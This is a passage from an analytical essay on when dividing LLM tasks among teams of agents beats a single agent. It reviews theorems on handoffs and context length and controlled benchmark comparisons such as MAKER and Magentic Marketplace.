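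The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, but understood the main idea of the proof only after the agents had finished it. He then turned the idea into a more general method and gave it back to the agents, which used it to prove further results. But *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that Cogentic had written six other papers in November from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved.

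Other teams have had similar success. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) reports that three specialised agents solved ten open problems in two months. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes agent teams that improved algorithms for quantum computers.

These results show that managed teams can do very difficult work, but not that the work needed a team, because none of these accounts compares the team with a single agent using the same model and budget.

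Mathematics also suits parallel work unusually well. Cogentic's agents write competing drafts, which don't have to fit together the way the bird and the background do in Yan's Flappy Bird example. Lemmas proved from the same assumptions can't contradict each other, but pieces of software that work alone can fail when combined. Yan also points out that the most spectacular demonstrations of agent teams, such as one that built a web browser, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

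Google's Co-Scientist has no such test for its main product, scientific hypotheses. According to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, a supervisor agent splits up a research goal and coordinates specialist agents. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that the system debates and refines its hypotheses, but scientists still have to find out whether the hypotheses are true.

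### One agent or many?

Supporters of managed teams agree with advocates of ecosystems that one context is often too small and that independent attempts and checks are valuable. They also agree with advocates of a single agent that somebody has to keep the decisions consistent. But they reject the assumption that the benefits of several agents require several owners.

In engineering terms, such a team is many agents. Xu and colleagues showed that one agent can play every role in a team, but only if all the roles work from the same history. Cognition's reviewer is useful because it doesn't have the coding agent's history, so merging the two would remove that benefit.

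The exact number of agents means less than it seems to, because it depends partly on how they are counted. After starting a certain number of subagents, Google's orchestrator saves everything it needs to files, starts a successor with the same goals and permissions, and shuts down. The successor counts as a new agent because it has a new context, although a single agent that compacts its history does something very similar and still counts as one.

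For the question of how agents will be deployed, the team is better counted as one participant, because all its agents work for the same principal and the owner can change their instructions or switch them off. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more than any one model. Cogentic is some evidence for that, but not evidence that the members of such a society will have different owners. If a company used a team like this to buy bearings, the supplier couldn't tell whether one agent or fifty had prepared the offer, and A2A wouldn't require the company to say.

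## When dividing a task among agents should help, in theory

Reports of successful agent teams rarely include a comparison with a single agent using the same model and budget, so it is hard to tell how much dividing the work contributed. Theory can isolate that contribution, but theorems published since 2025 seem to contradict each other. Some show that one agent can always do at least as well as a team with the same information, while others show that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer.

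The theorems can all be correct because they leave out different things. Those in favour of one agent leave out the accuracy lost when a context is long, and the main one in favour of teams leaves out the extra computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) includes both in one model, which can be used to calculate when dividing the work should help.

### A summary can't add information

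An agent that hands over work usually sends a summary. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, limits what the summary can contain. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context, and M a message that an agent writes using only C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. Processing can lose information about the answer, but it can't create any.

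Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to agents. A single agent works from C, while a later agent in a team works from M. The single agent could write M itself and then apply whatever method the later agent uses, so the lowest error rate possible with C can't be higher than the lowest possible with M.

Suppose an online service fails, and the cause is equally likely to be any of four components. The logs contain enough information to tell which one, so an ideal reader of the logs always identifies it. But an agent that receives only the summary "it was the database or the network" will be right half the time.

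The guarantee depends on what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", which real models don't achieve. If the logs are very long, a single agent might find the decisive entry only one time in five and otherwise guess. It would then be right 40% of the time (20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%), less often than the agent with the summary. Subagents that each read a short part of the logs might write that summary reliably.

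The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares the summary with the full context, not with the part of the context that the agent uses. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will become competitive when a single agent becomes bad enough at using its context, and their experiments with corrupted text partly support the prediction.

### What another agent would have to contribute

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result for any team in which work passes from agent to agent without looping back. Their model distinguishes outside information, such as the user's request or a tool's output, from the messages agents write to each other.

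A team of agents can't have a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision maker that has all the same outside information and draws the best possible conclusion from it. This holds whatever the penalty for each kind of mistake. For example, a planner, a worker and a critic that all read the same documents can reorganise the evidence or lose some of it, but they can't add to it.

Ao and colleagues also calculate how much is lost when an agent receives a message instead of the full context. If the penalty is logarithmic, the loss is exactly the information about the answer that the full context contains and the message omits. In the outage example, identifying one of four components takes two bits. The summary supplies one, so the handoff loses the other.

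An additional agent can improve on this by bringing in new outside information, such as the result of running a program. In a small experiment by Ao and colleagues, a planner assigned service appointments using short reports and got five of eight cases right. A fresh reviewer with the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could request the original records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case.

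Eight cases are too few for precise measurement, but the researchers also calculated that the planner's decisions were already the best that the reports could support, so thinking longer about the reports would not have reliably improved them. The planner could presumably have requested the records itself, so the experiment shows that more information helps, though getting it may not require more agents.

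The theorem limits what a team can achieve relative to an ideal decision maker, which would gain nothing from a clean context because it could ignore irrelevant text and question its own assumptions. Real agents can fall well short of this ideal, so the theorem is compatible with Cognition's finding that a reviewer works best with a clean context.

### Several attempts at each step

*On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains the theorem most favourable to teams. The paper describes a task by its depth d, the number of sequential steps, and its width w, the number of different skills each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it gets a step right with probability s = qʷ and the whole task right with probability sᵈ.

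In the team, N agents attempt each step independently. If at least one of them finds the correct answer, an aggregator picks it out with probability r. The team's chance of completing the task is then

[r(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ

The published definition applies r only once per task, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs apply it at every step, which is also how r is used here.

Suppose one agent gets 90% of steps right, a team has three such agents, and the aggregator's r is 0.95. All three agents fail together once in 1,000 steps, so the team gets about 94.9% of steps right.

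| Steps | One agent succeeds | Team succeeds | Team's success relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 59.3% | 1.7 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.3% | 14 times |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.5% | about 200 times |

The team's relative advantage grows without limit as the number of steps increases, although by 100 steps the team almost always fails too. Greater width also increases the advantage, but only up to a limit. On a one-step task, this team could never succeed more than 2.85 times as often as one agent, however many skills the step required.

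A small change to the aggregator can reverse the result. If r falls to 0.9, the team gets 89.9% of steps right, slightly fewer than a single agent, and the single agent's lead grows with every step. The theorem covers only cases where the team is already ahead.

The team also makes three attempts and combines the results for every attempt the single agent makes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that teams use more resources, but their formula doesn't account for this. With the same resources, a single agent could try each step three times or think for longer.

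Anchan and Sen make the more basic point that nobody in this model divides the task. Every agent attempts every step, and none hands work to a successor. The theorem shows the value of repeated attempts, so it provides little support for splitting a job among specialists.

Tang and colleagues also tested teams of four to six agents on mathematics problems and short essays, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. As predicted, the teams' advantage grew with both depth and width, but more with depth. In the writing tasks, teams and single agents wrote about equally well, but single agents more often broke a rule, for example by omitting a required keyword. However, these teams debated complete answers, so the experiments didn't directly test the formula's assumption that a team chooses an answer at every step.

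*ALIGN* (2026) gives one agent and a team the same total number of attempts, to remove the difference in computation, and proves that the team can still do better when the agents' preferences differ from those of the person they work for. Each agent submits only the answer it prefers, so a team gives the person more answers to choose from. Ao's ideal decision maker has no such conflict, because it minimises the same loss used to judge the team's result.

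### Weighing long contexts against handoffs

Anchan and Sen model a task in which each agent does some of the steps and then hands over to the next. A fresh agent avoids the mistakes that come with a long context, but it has only a summary of the earlier work.

They measure both effects by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of success. The chance of completing several steps is the product of the chances for each step, so the log-losses add up. If the total is G, the chance of completing them all is e⁻ᴳ. A small log-loss is close to the chance of failure, so 0.01 means a failure rate of about 1%.

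Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose these figures as plausible illustrations:

- With c tokens in its context, an agent has a log-loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c on each step.
- The task statement takes up 1,000 tokens, and each step adds 400.
- An agent that takes over starts with the task statement and a 300-token summary.
- Each handoff adds a log-loss of 0.02, which reduces the chance of success by about 2%.

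A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at step t, so its log-loss on that step is 0.007 + 0.002t. Its failure rate rises from 0.9% on the first step to 19% on the hundredth. Over L steps, its total log-loss is 0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1). For 20 steps, the total is 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56, so the chance of success is e⁻⁰·⁵⁶, or 57%. For 100 steps, the total is 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8, and the chance of success is 0.002%.

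Now suppose each agent does five steps. The first agent has a total log-loss of 0.065. Each later agent also has a summary in its context, which raises its log-loss to 0.0725, and the handoff adds 0.02, making 0.0925. Twenty steps take four agents, with a total of 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425. A hundred steps take 20 agents, with a total of 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225.

| Arrangement | Success at 20 steps | Success at 100 steps |
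|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57% | 0.002% |
| A new agent every five steps | 71% | 16% |
| A new agent every step | 56% | 4.8% |

For a short ledger, changing agents at every step is worse than using one agent, because the handoffs add more loss than they remove. With 21 steps, the single agent has a total log-loss of 0.609, against 0.619 for the one-step agents. With 22 steps, the one-step agents do better, at 0.650 against 0.660. The five-step agents are already ahead at eight steps. If each handoff added 0.05 to the loss, the one-step agents would not pull ahead until 52 steps.

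For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly the square root of 2h/(λk), where h is the handoff loss, λ is the extra log-loss per token of context and k is the number of tokens each step adds. In the example this gives 4.5 steps. The best number rises with the handoff loss and falls if the model's performance degrades faster as the context grows.

If context length made no difference to accuracy, the single agent would match or beat every division of the work, since each handoff could only do harm. Tran and Kiela, and Ao and colleagues, reach the same conclusion for an agent that makes perfect use of its context.

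In this calculation, a single agent that compacted its history into a 300-token summary every five steps would have the same chance of success. The model therefore supports using fresh contexts more than it supports using teams of agents, and it gives no reason for the contexts to belong to different owners.

### What to put in a handoff

How much is lost in a handoff depends on what the agents pass on. Anchan and Sen discuss an extreme case, in which Meyerson and colleagues solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of about a million steps without an error. Each step went to new agents, which received the position of every disk and voted on the next move.

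Passing on the full position was essential. If each of a million handoffs had a 0.00001 chance of losing essential information, the chance of success would fall to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, even if every move were otherwise perfect. A few numbers are enough to describe the state of a puzzle, but writing down everything that matters about a half-finished program or a negotiation is much harder.

When several agents report to a coordinator, the best report for one of them can depend on what the others report, so even identical agents can do better with different instructions. Ao and colleagues calculate an example in which 128 identical agents each check one record and can send only one of two messages. The coordinator then looks up whatever it still needs. If every agent reports whether any resource is available, the coordinator makes 32 further lookups on average. If 44 agents do that and the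 rest report whether one particular resource is available, it makes about 24.

### When copies fail together

Repeated attempts help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and several copies of it take a majority vote. If their failures are independent, a vote among three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote among 11 only 0.03%.

Copies of one model have the same training and often the same context, so a question that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Anchan and Sen represent this by assuming that, with probability ρ, all the copies share one result, right or wrong, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. If each copy fails with probability ε, the failure rate of a vote among the copies can't fall below ρε, however many take part.

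With ρ = 0.2 and the same 10% failure rate for each copy, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 2%. Three copies bring it to 4.2% and 11 copies to 2.02%, so another thousand copies would lower it by at most 0.02 percentage points. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* also reports strongly diminishing returns from identical agents, but substantial further gains from agents with different models, prompts or tools. This agrees with part of Singer and Garzino Demo's argument from diversity.

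Instead of running more copies, a developer can let one agent think for longer, but this also has a limit. In one example from Anchan and Sen, an agent fails 16% of the time with the normal budget and would still fail 8% of the time with unlimited thinking. A vote among many copies can do better than 8% only if ρ is below about 0.5. To choose between the two methods, a developer has to measure which one leaves fewer failures at equal cost.

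Shared failures also weaken checking. Suppose a reviewer would normally catch 80% of mistakes, but half the time, whatever caused the mistake also misleads the reviewer. The reviewer then catches only 40%. Anchan and Sen suggest that a reviewer with a fresh context might share fewer of the original agent's failures, which would help explain Cognition's results, but they haven't tested this.

### A test of the predictions

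Anchan and Sen also tested their model on computer-generated ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, 100 of each length. Some entries cancelled or reversed an earlier transaction and identified it only by its number, so an agent had to find the amount in its history or in a handoff note. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model.

The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong with under 2,000 tokens of context and 71% with over 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, the researchers ran the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once with a note. They used these measurements to predict how often a single agent would succeed and how often a chain of agents that each handle five steps would.

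| Steps | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

A ledger counts as a success here if the agents got every change to the balance right, apart from percentage fees, and every note carried the balance forward correctly. The researchers left out fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong. The five-step agents also got the final balance exactly right more often, in 64% of ledgers versus 49% at 20 steps and 10% versus 0% at 100.

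Every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result, and the model correctly predicted the winner at all three lengths. This is good evidence that the two effects matter, but weaker evidence for the exact crossover. The model put the crossover at 10 steps, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27 by the researchers' own estimate, and they tested nothing shorter than 20. The measured handoff loss is also so uncertain that it could be zero.

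The researchers chose their analysis only after finishing all the runs, although the inputs to their prediction came from the single-agent and handoff runs. The chain of agents also generated about twice as much text as the single agent at 20 steps, mostly in handoff notes. At 100 steps the two generated about the same amount, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing history at every step.

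The test covered only one task and one model, so it can't show where the crossover lies for other work. An earlier trial with the same model shows how much this can vary. Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems, and the share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% with about 100 tokens of context to 6% with 63,000. But as the context grew, the model more often failed to put its answer in the required format, from never with the shortest context to 25.5% of the time with the longest. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix that without any handoff.

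Better models should reach the crossover at longer ledger lengths, because they lose less accuracy as their contexts grow. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than gpt-oss-20b, so they could probably reconcile much longer ledgers before a handoff became worthwhile. Better models may also write better notes, which would make a handoff worthwhile at shorter lengths. The formula includes both effects, but nobody has yet published the measurements for a leading model.

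### When the information belongs to different owners

The ideal decision maker in Ao and colleagues' theorem has all the outside information that any member of the team has. A company can come close to this by giving one agent access to all its files, but a buyer and a supplier can do so only if one of them reveals its secrets.

Suppose a bearing costs a supplier either £2.20 or £2.80 to make, and a bicycle maker will pay at most either £2.50 or £3.00. A decision maker with both figures could approve every worthwhile deal, which is every combination except a cost of £2.80 with a limit of £2.50. The bicycle maker's agent knows only its employer's limit. If that limit is £2.50, the agent can't tell whether a deal is possible, however capable it is and however well it uses its context.

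The supplier's agent therefore has the kind of new outside information that makes another agent useful. Ao and colleagues note that once agents have different private information, designing a team involves more than deciding how to compress shared evidence. The ideal decision maker would still do at least as well as the two agents, but neither company can build it alone.

The companies also want different prices, whereas the theorem uses one measure of loss for the whole team. The supplier's agent may have reason to overstate the supplier's costs, and a longer summary wouldn't correct that. The theorems in favour of a single agent therefore don't show that one could replace the two negotiators. They also don't show that the supplier needs an agent, since a price list with bearings at £2.45 would give the bicycle maker's agent all the information it needed.

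## What controlled comparisons have found

Anchan and Sen's ledger test covered one way of dividing one kind of task. Larger experiments have compared single agents with teams on many tasks, giving both the same model and roughly the same amount of computation. Dividing the work raised the success rate by 81% on one benchmark and cut it by 70% on another.

### The largest comparison

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five architectures were a single agent and four types of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). Teams usually had three working agents. Every system had the same tools and task instructions. To equalise computation, they gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member.

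The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the best and worst reported team results as percentage changes from that rate. On financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means that the team succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for the single agent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
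| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

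Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so teams made almost no difference overall.

Records of the runs help explain the extremes. When a team analysed a company, one agent could study news and regulation while another read the company's filings and a third assessed its operations. A single agent had to do these in turn, and its research was shallower and narrower. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent had useful work, because looking up the recipe takes an instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

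The computation may not have been as equal as the researchers intended. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture, but also that centralised teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, although the success rates were almost the same. The two figures must count tokens differently, and the teams probably used more in total, which would have given them an advantage. The budgets were also small, with a limit of ten rounds for a single agent, so these experiments reveal little about jobs that fill an agent's context over several hours.

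### The 45% threshold

Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Plausibly, this is because a good single agent leaves a team less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. The pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

There are exceptions. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on office tasks, even though one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Centralised teams lost 19.2% on command-line tasks, even though one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

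Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The threshold depends on an interaction, meaning that the effect of extra agents changes as the single agent's score rises. This interaction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the researchers accounted for the fact that results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. The direct effect of the single agent's score remained significant, but that mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

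The 45% figure is also imprecise. It is the ratio of two coefficients in the researchers' equation, and the numerator can't be distinguished from zero. Chance may also exaggerate the pattern, because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration. A single agent that happened to do well on those tasks would make the team look worse by comparison.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures cause. They call this trace-level error amplification, and set it at 1 for a single agent. It was 17.2 for independent teams, whose agents never check each other's work, and 4.4 for centralised teams, in which an orchestrator reviews the results before combining them.

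Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7% and single agents on 53.4%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, so their amplification figure of 17 doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The amplification figure also did little to predict success once the researchers took other measures of coordination into account.

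Checking by an orchestrator reduced some kinds of mistake. Failures to use information established earlier fell by about two thirds, to 8.3%. This is surprising given Anthropic's comparison of handoffs to a game of telephone, and suggests that an orchestrator can restore details as well as lose them.

Independent teams may have done badly because the final step only joined their outputs together. It did not compare them or take a vote, so it lost the main advantage of having several attempts.

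### What the prediction can do

The researchers then fitted an equation to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the rest.

The equation explained about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it hadn't been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). The rest came from chance or from factors the equation leaves out. A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

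The equation also identified the best of the five architectures for 87% of the held-back configurations. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and choosing by the model's ability alone was right 54% of the time. An equation can rank architectures well even if it predicts their scores badly. For example, it might predict 60% for a team and 50% for a single agent when the true scores are 40% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the team is still the right choice.

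This success applies to the six benchmarks the equation was fitted to. When the researchers tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a score of 56%, but this was the wrong architecture for all three models.

| Model | One agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
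| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The best of the four teams beat the single agent with all three models, so better models had not made teams useless for web research. But picking the best team after seeing the scores biases the comparison towards teams, and GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily be chance. The two Gemini gains are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Kim and colleagues also ran 13 teams with mixed models, which is relevant to the argument that diverse agents do better. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. But 12 of the 13 teams combined larger and smaller models from the same company, so the comparison barely tests whether models with different training make different mistakes.

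### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of agent team on questions that require combining several facts. They used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and limited the total tokens each system could use for reasoning. Another model marked the answers.

In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers did them in order and a final agent wrote the answer. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered and a judge picked one answer. The table shows average accuracy across the models and both sets of questions.

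| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of only 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead. By 10,000, debate and the ensemble had almost caught up, but they used more tokens. On one set of questions, a single DeepSeek agent used an average of 960 reasoning tokens and got 45.6% right, while the ensemble used 3,163 and got 45.8% right. The budgets were upper limits, so systems with equal budgets could do different amounts of reasoning.

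Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On the harder questions, with a 5,000-token limit, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. Telling the single agent to consider possible ambiguities before answering raised its score to 45.5%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The single agent and the sequential team often succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, both correctly answered the same 265 of the 1,175 harder questions. The single agent also answered 124 that the team missed, while the team answered 72 that the single agent missed. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly but also led the team away from the question.

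Teams did better than single agents when the researchers badly corrupted the text. With 30% of the words replaced at random, a single Qwen agent led the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%, but with 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics never put the team ahead, so irrelevant text alone may not justify dividing the work.

### Faults in the measurements

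Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's reasoning budget is a guide rather than a strict limit, and that its token counts are hard to interpret. With a 10,000-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a reported average of 1,687 reasoning tokens, but the reasoning text it returned was only about 359 tokens long, nearly the same as with a 1,000-token budget. The missing tokens may be reasoning that Google doesn't show.

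Setting the same token budget for a team and a single agent could favour the team, because each of its agents makes a separate call and produces its own reasoning. With a 1,000-token budget, a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents working in sequence returned about 693 tokens of reasoning, while a single agent returned about 390. Researchers who matched only the requested budgets could mistake the effect of this extra reasoning for a benefit of teamwork.

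The questions may also be a problem. When another model thoroughly reworded them, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's score rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. The new questions may simply have been clearer. The researchers suspect that models had memorised the originals, but memorisation would normally make unfamiliar wording harder. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team after the rewording.

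### Repeated attempts against designed teams

A single agent can also use extra computation to answer the same question several times and take a majority vote. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a majority vote over five attempts by a single agent with six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents. The tests covered science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research, and used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

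Voting usually matched or beat the designed teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The clear exception was advanced mathematics, where teams running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially better than voting. GPT-5 with voting also beat the most sophisticated GPT-4o teams while using less than half as many tokens, so working in teams did not make up for the weaker model.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Kim and colleagues, in which independent teams also made separate attempts but did poorly. The vote probably explains much of the difference, because it discards an answer that only one attempt supports, whereas joining all the answers together keeps the mistakes. The two studies also label similar methods differently. Jwalapuram and colleagues count repeated attempts as a single-agent method, so their result supports "one agent" only in that sense.

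Many of the automatically designed teams worked much like simple voting but cost more to run. One framework, AFlow, searches for a good workflow by testing many candidates. Half of its 14 final designs ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another framework, DyLAN, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. DyLAN's accuracy was 53.4% when its agents had specialist roles and 54.4% when every agent was called an "assistant", which is evidence against relying on role prompts to create useful diversity.

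### A team designed by experts

Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and which investor got there first or last. The calculations for different investors are independent, and most of the price data is irrelevant to any one of them.

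The researchers designed their own team of agents for this task. One agent turns the question into a structured plan. An ordinary computer program then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent finds the relevant prices and another does the calculations. The program compares the results and picks the winner.

With GPT-5, the expert team solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for voting over five attempts at a similar cost. The best automatically designed team scored only 6 percentage points higher than voting and cost almost twice as much. With GPT-OSS-120B, the expert team raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o didn't benefit, because it kept making mistakes in the searches and calculations themselves.

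The result shows that a well-chosen division of labour can help far more than repeated attempts. But the same researchers designed both the task and the team, and they had a fixed program do much of the coordination. A single agent that wrote its own code to search the price tables might do just as well, and a comparison with voting can't rule that out. The expert team is also good only at this kind of problem, while the automatic frameworks were meant for many kinds.

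### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division of labour. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually manage five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

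MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. For each move, several agents received the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks. Each agent then proposed a move and the position that would result. The system accepted the first proposal to lead by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong.

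If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model made one mistake in every 1,000 moves, it would almost certainly fail without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of three would raise this to 99.9%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, some moves were unusually difficult for the model, including one that took 18 rounds of voting, but the system still made no errors.

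Small subtasks make this kind of voting affordable because independent answers can easily agree on a single move but are much less likely to match exactly across a long sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each agent.

Planning a crafted item in Minecraft is also sequential, but teams of agents did badly at it. They had a fixed budget and divided jobs that were already short, whereas MAKER's handoffs lost nothing important and it spent extra computation checking every move.

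MAKER tests the ability to carry out a plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle. Each agent makes just one call to the model, so a single agent that cleared its context after every move and voted on the next one would be almost the same system. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using small steps and frequent checks, but much weaker evidence for using a team of agents.

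### Tests on current models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these comparisons on models released in the second half of 2026. The newest experiment, which Anchan and Sen published in October 2026, used gpt-oss-20b, a small model. The most advanced models in the other experiments were GPT-5.2 and early versions of Gemini 3, which are well behind GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

It is hard to tell whether results from newer models would favour single agents or teams. When Tran and Kiela tested a preview of Gemini 3 Pro with an unlimited budget, the single agent scored 49.1% and the sequential team 48.9%. In web research, however, teams of Gemini 3 agents gained far more than teams of older models had. The expert-designed team also helped GPT-5 more than it helped weaker models. A better model may need less help with a given task but also be better at following a complicated division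 of labour.

### Agents with different interests

In all these experiments, the agents in a team worked towards the same answer. None had information to keep from the others or an employer who would lose if another agent succeeded, so the results can help a company organise its own agents but not deal with a supplier's.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, studies agents whose interests do conflict. It simulates a market in which some agents act for customers and others for competing businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent doesn't initially know which businesses offer what the customer wants, or at what price. The businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose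 orders and pay.

The researchers measured how much each customer gained:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants an $11 plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and values this at $22. If the customer pays $10 for the flautas, they gain $12 if the restaurant has live music and lose $10 if it doesn't.

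When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total gain. With a more realistic search, results were worse, but the leading commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of its other features.

Increasing the list of search results from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than making a better offer did. In a real ecosystem, this would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their prices or services.

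The experiment shows that agents with different principals and private information can reach good deals, at least when they can find each other easily, but not that both sides need agents. The best possible result came from choosing the cheapest business that met every requirement, using complete information about menus, prices and features. If the restaurants had published this information in a searchable database, a customer's agent could have made the same choice without talking to anyone. Bansal and colleagues argue that conversation is useful when a business can't list every option it could offer, but the simulated restaurants had fixed menus.

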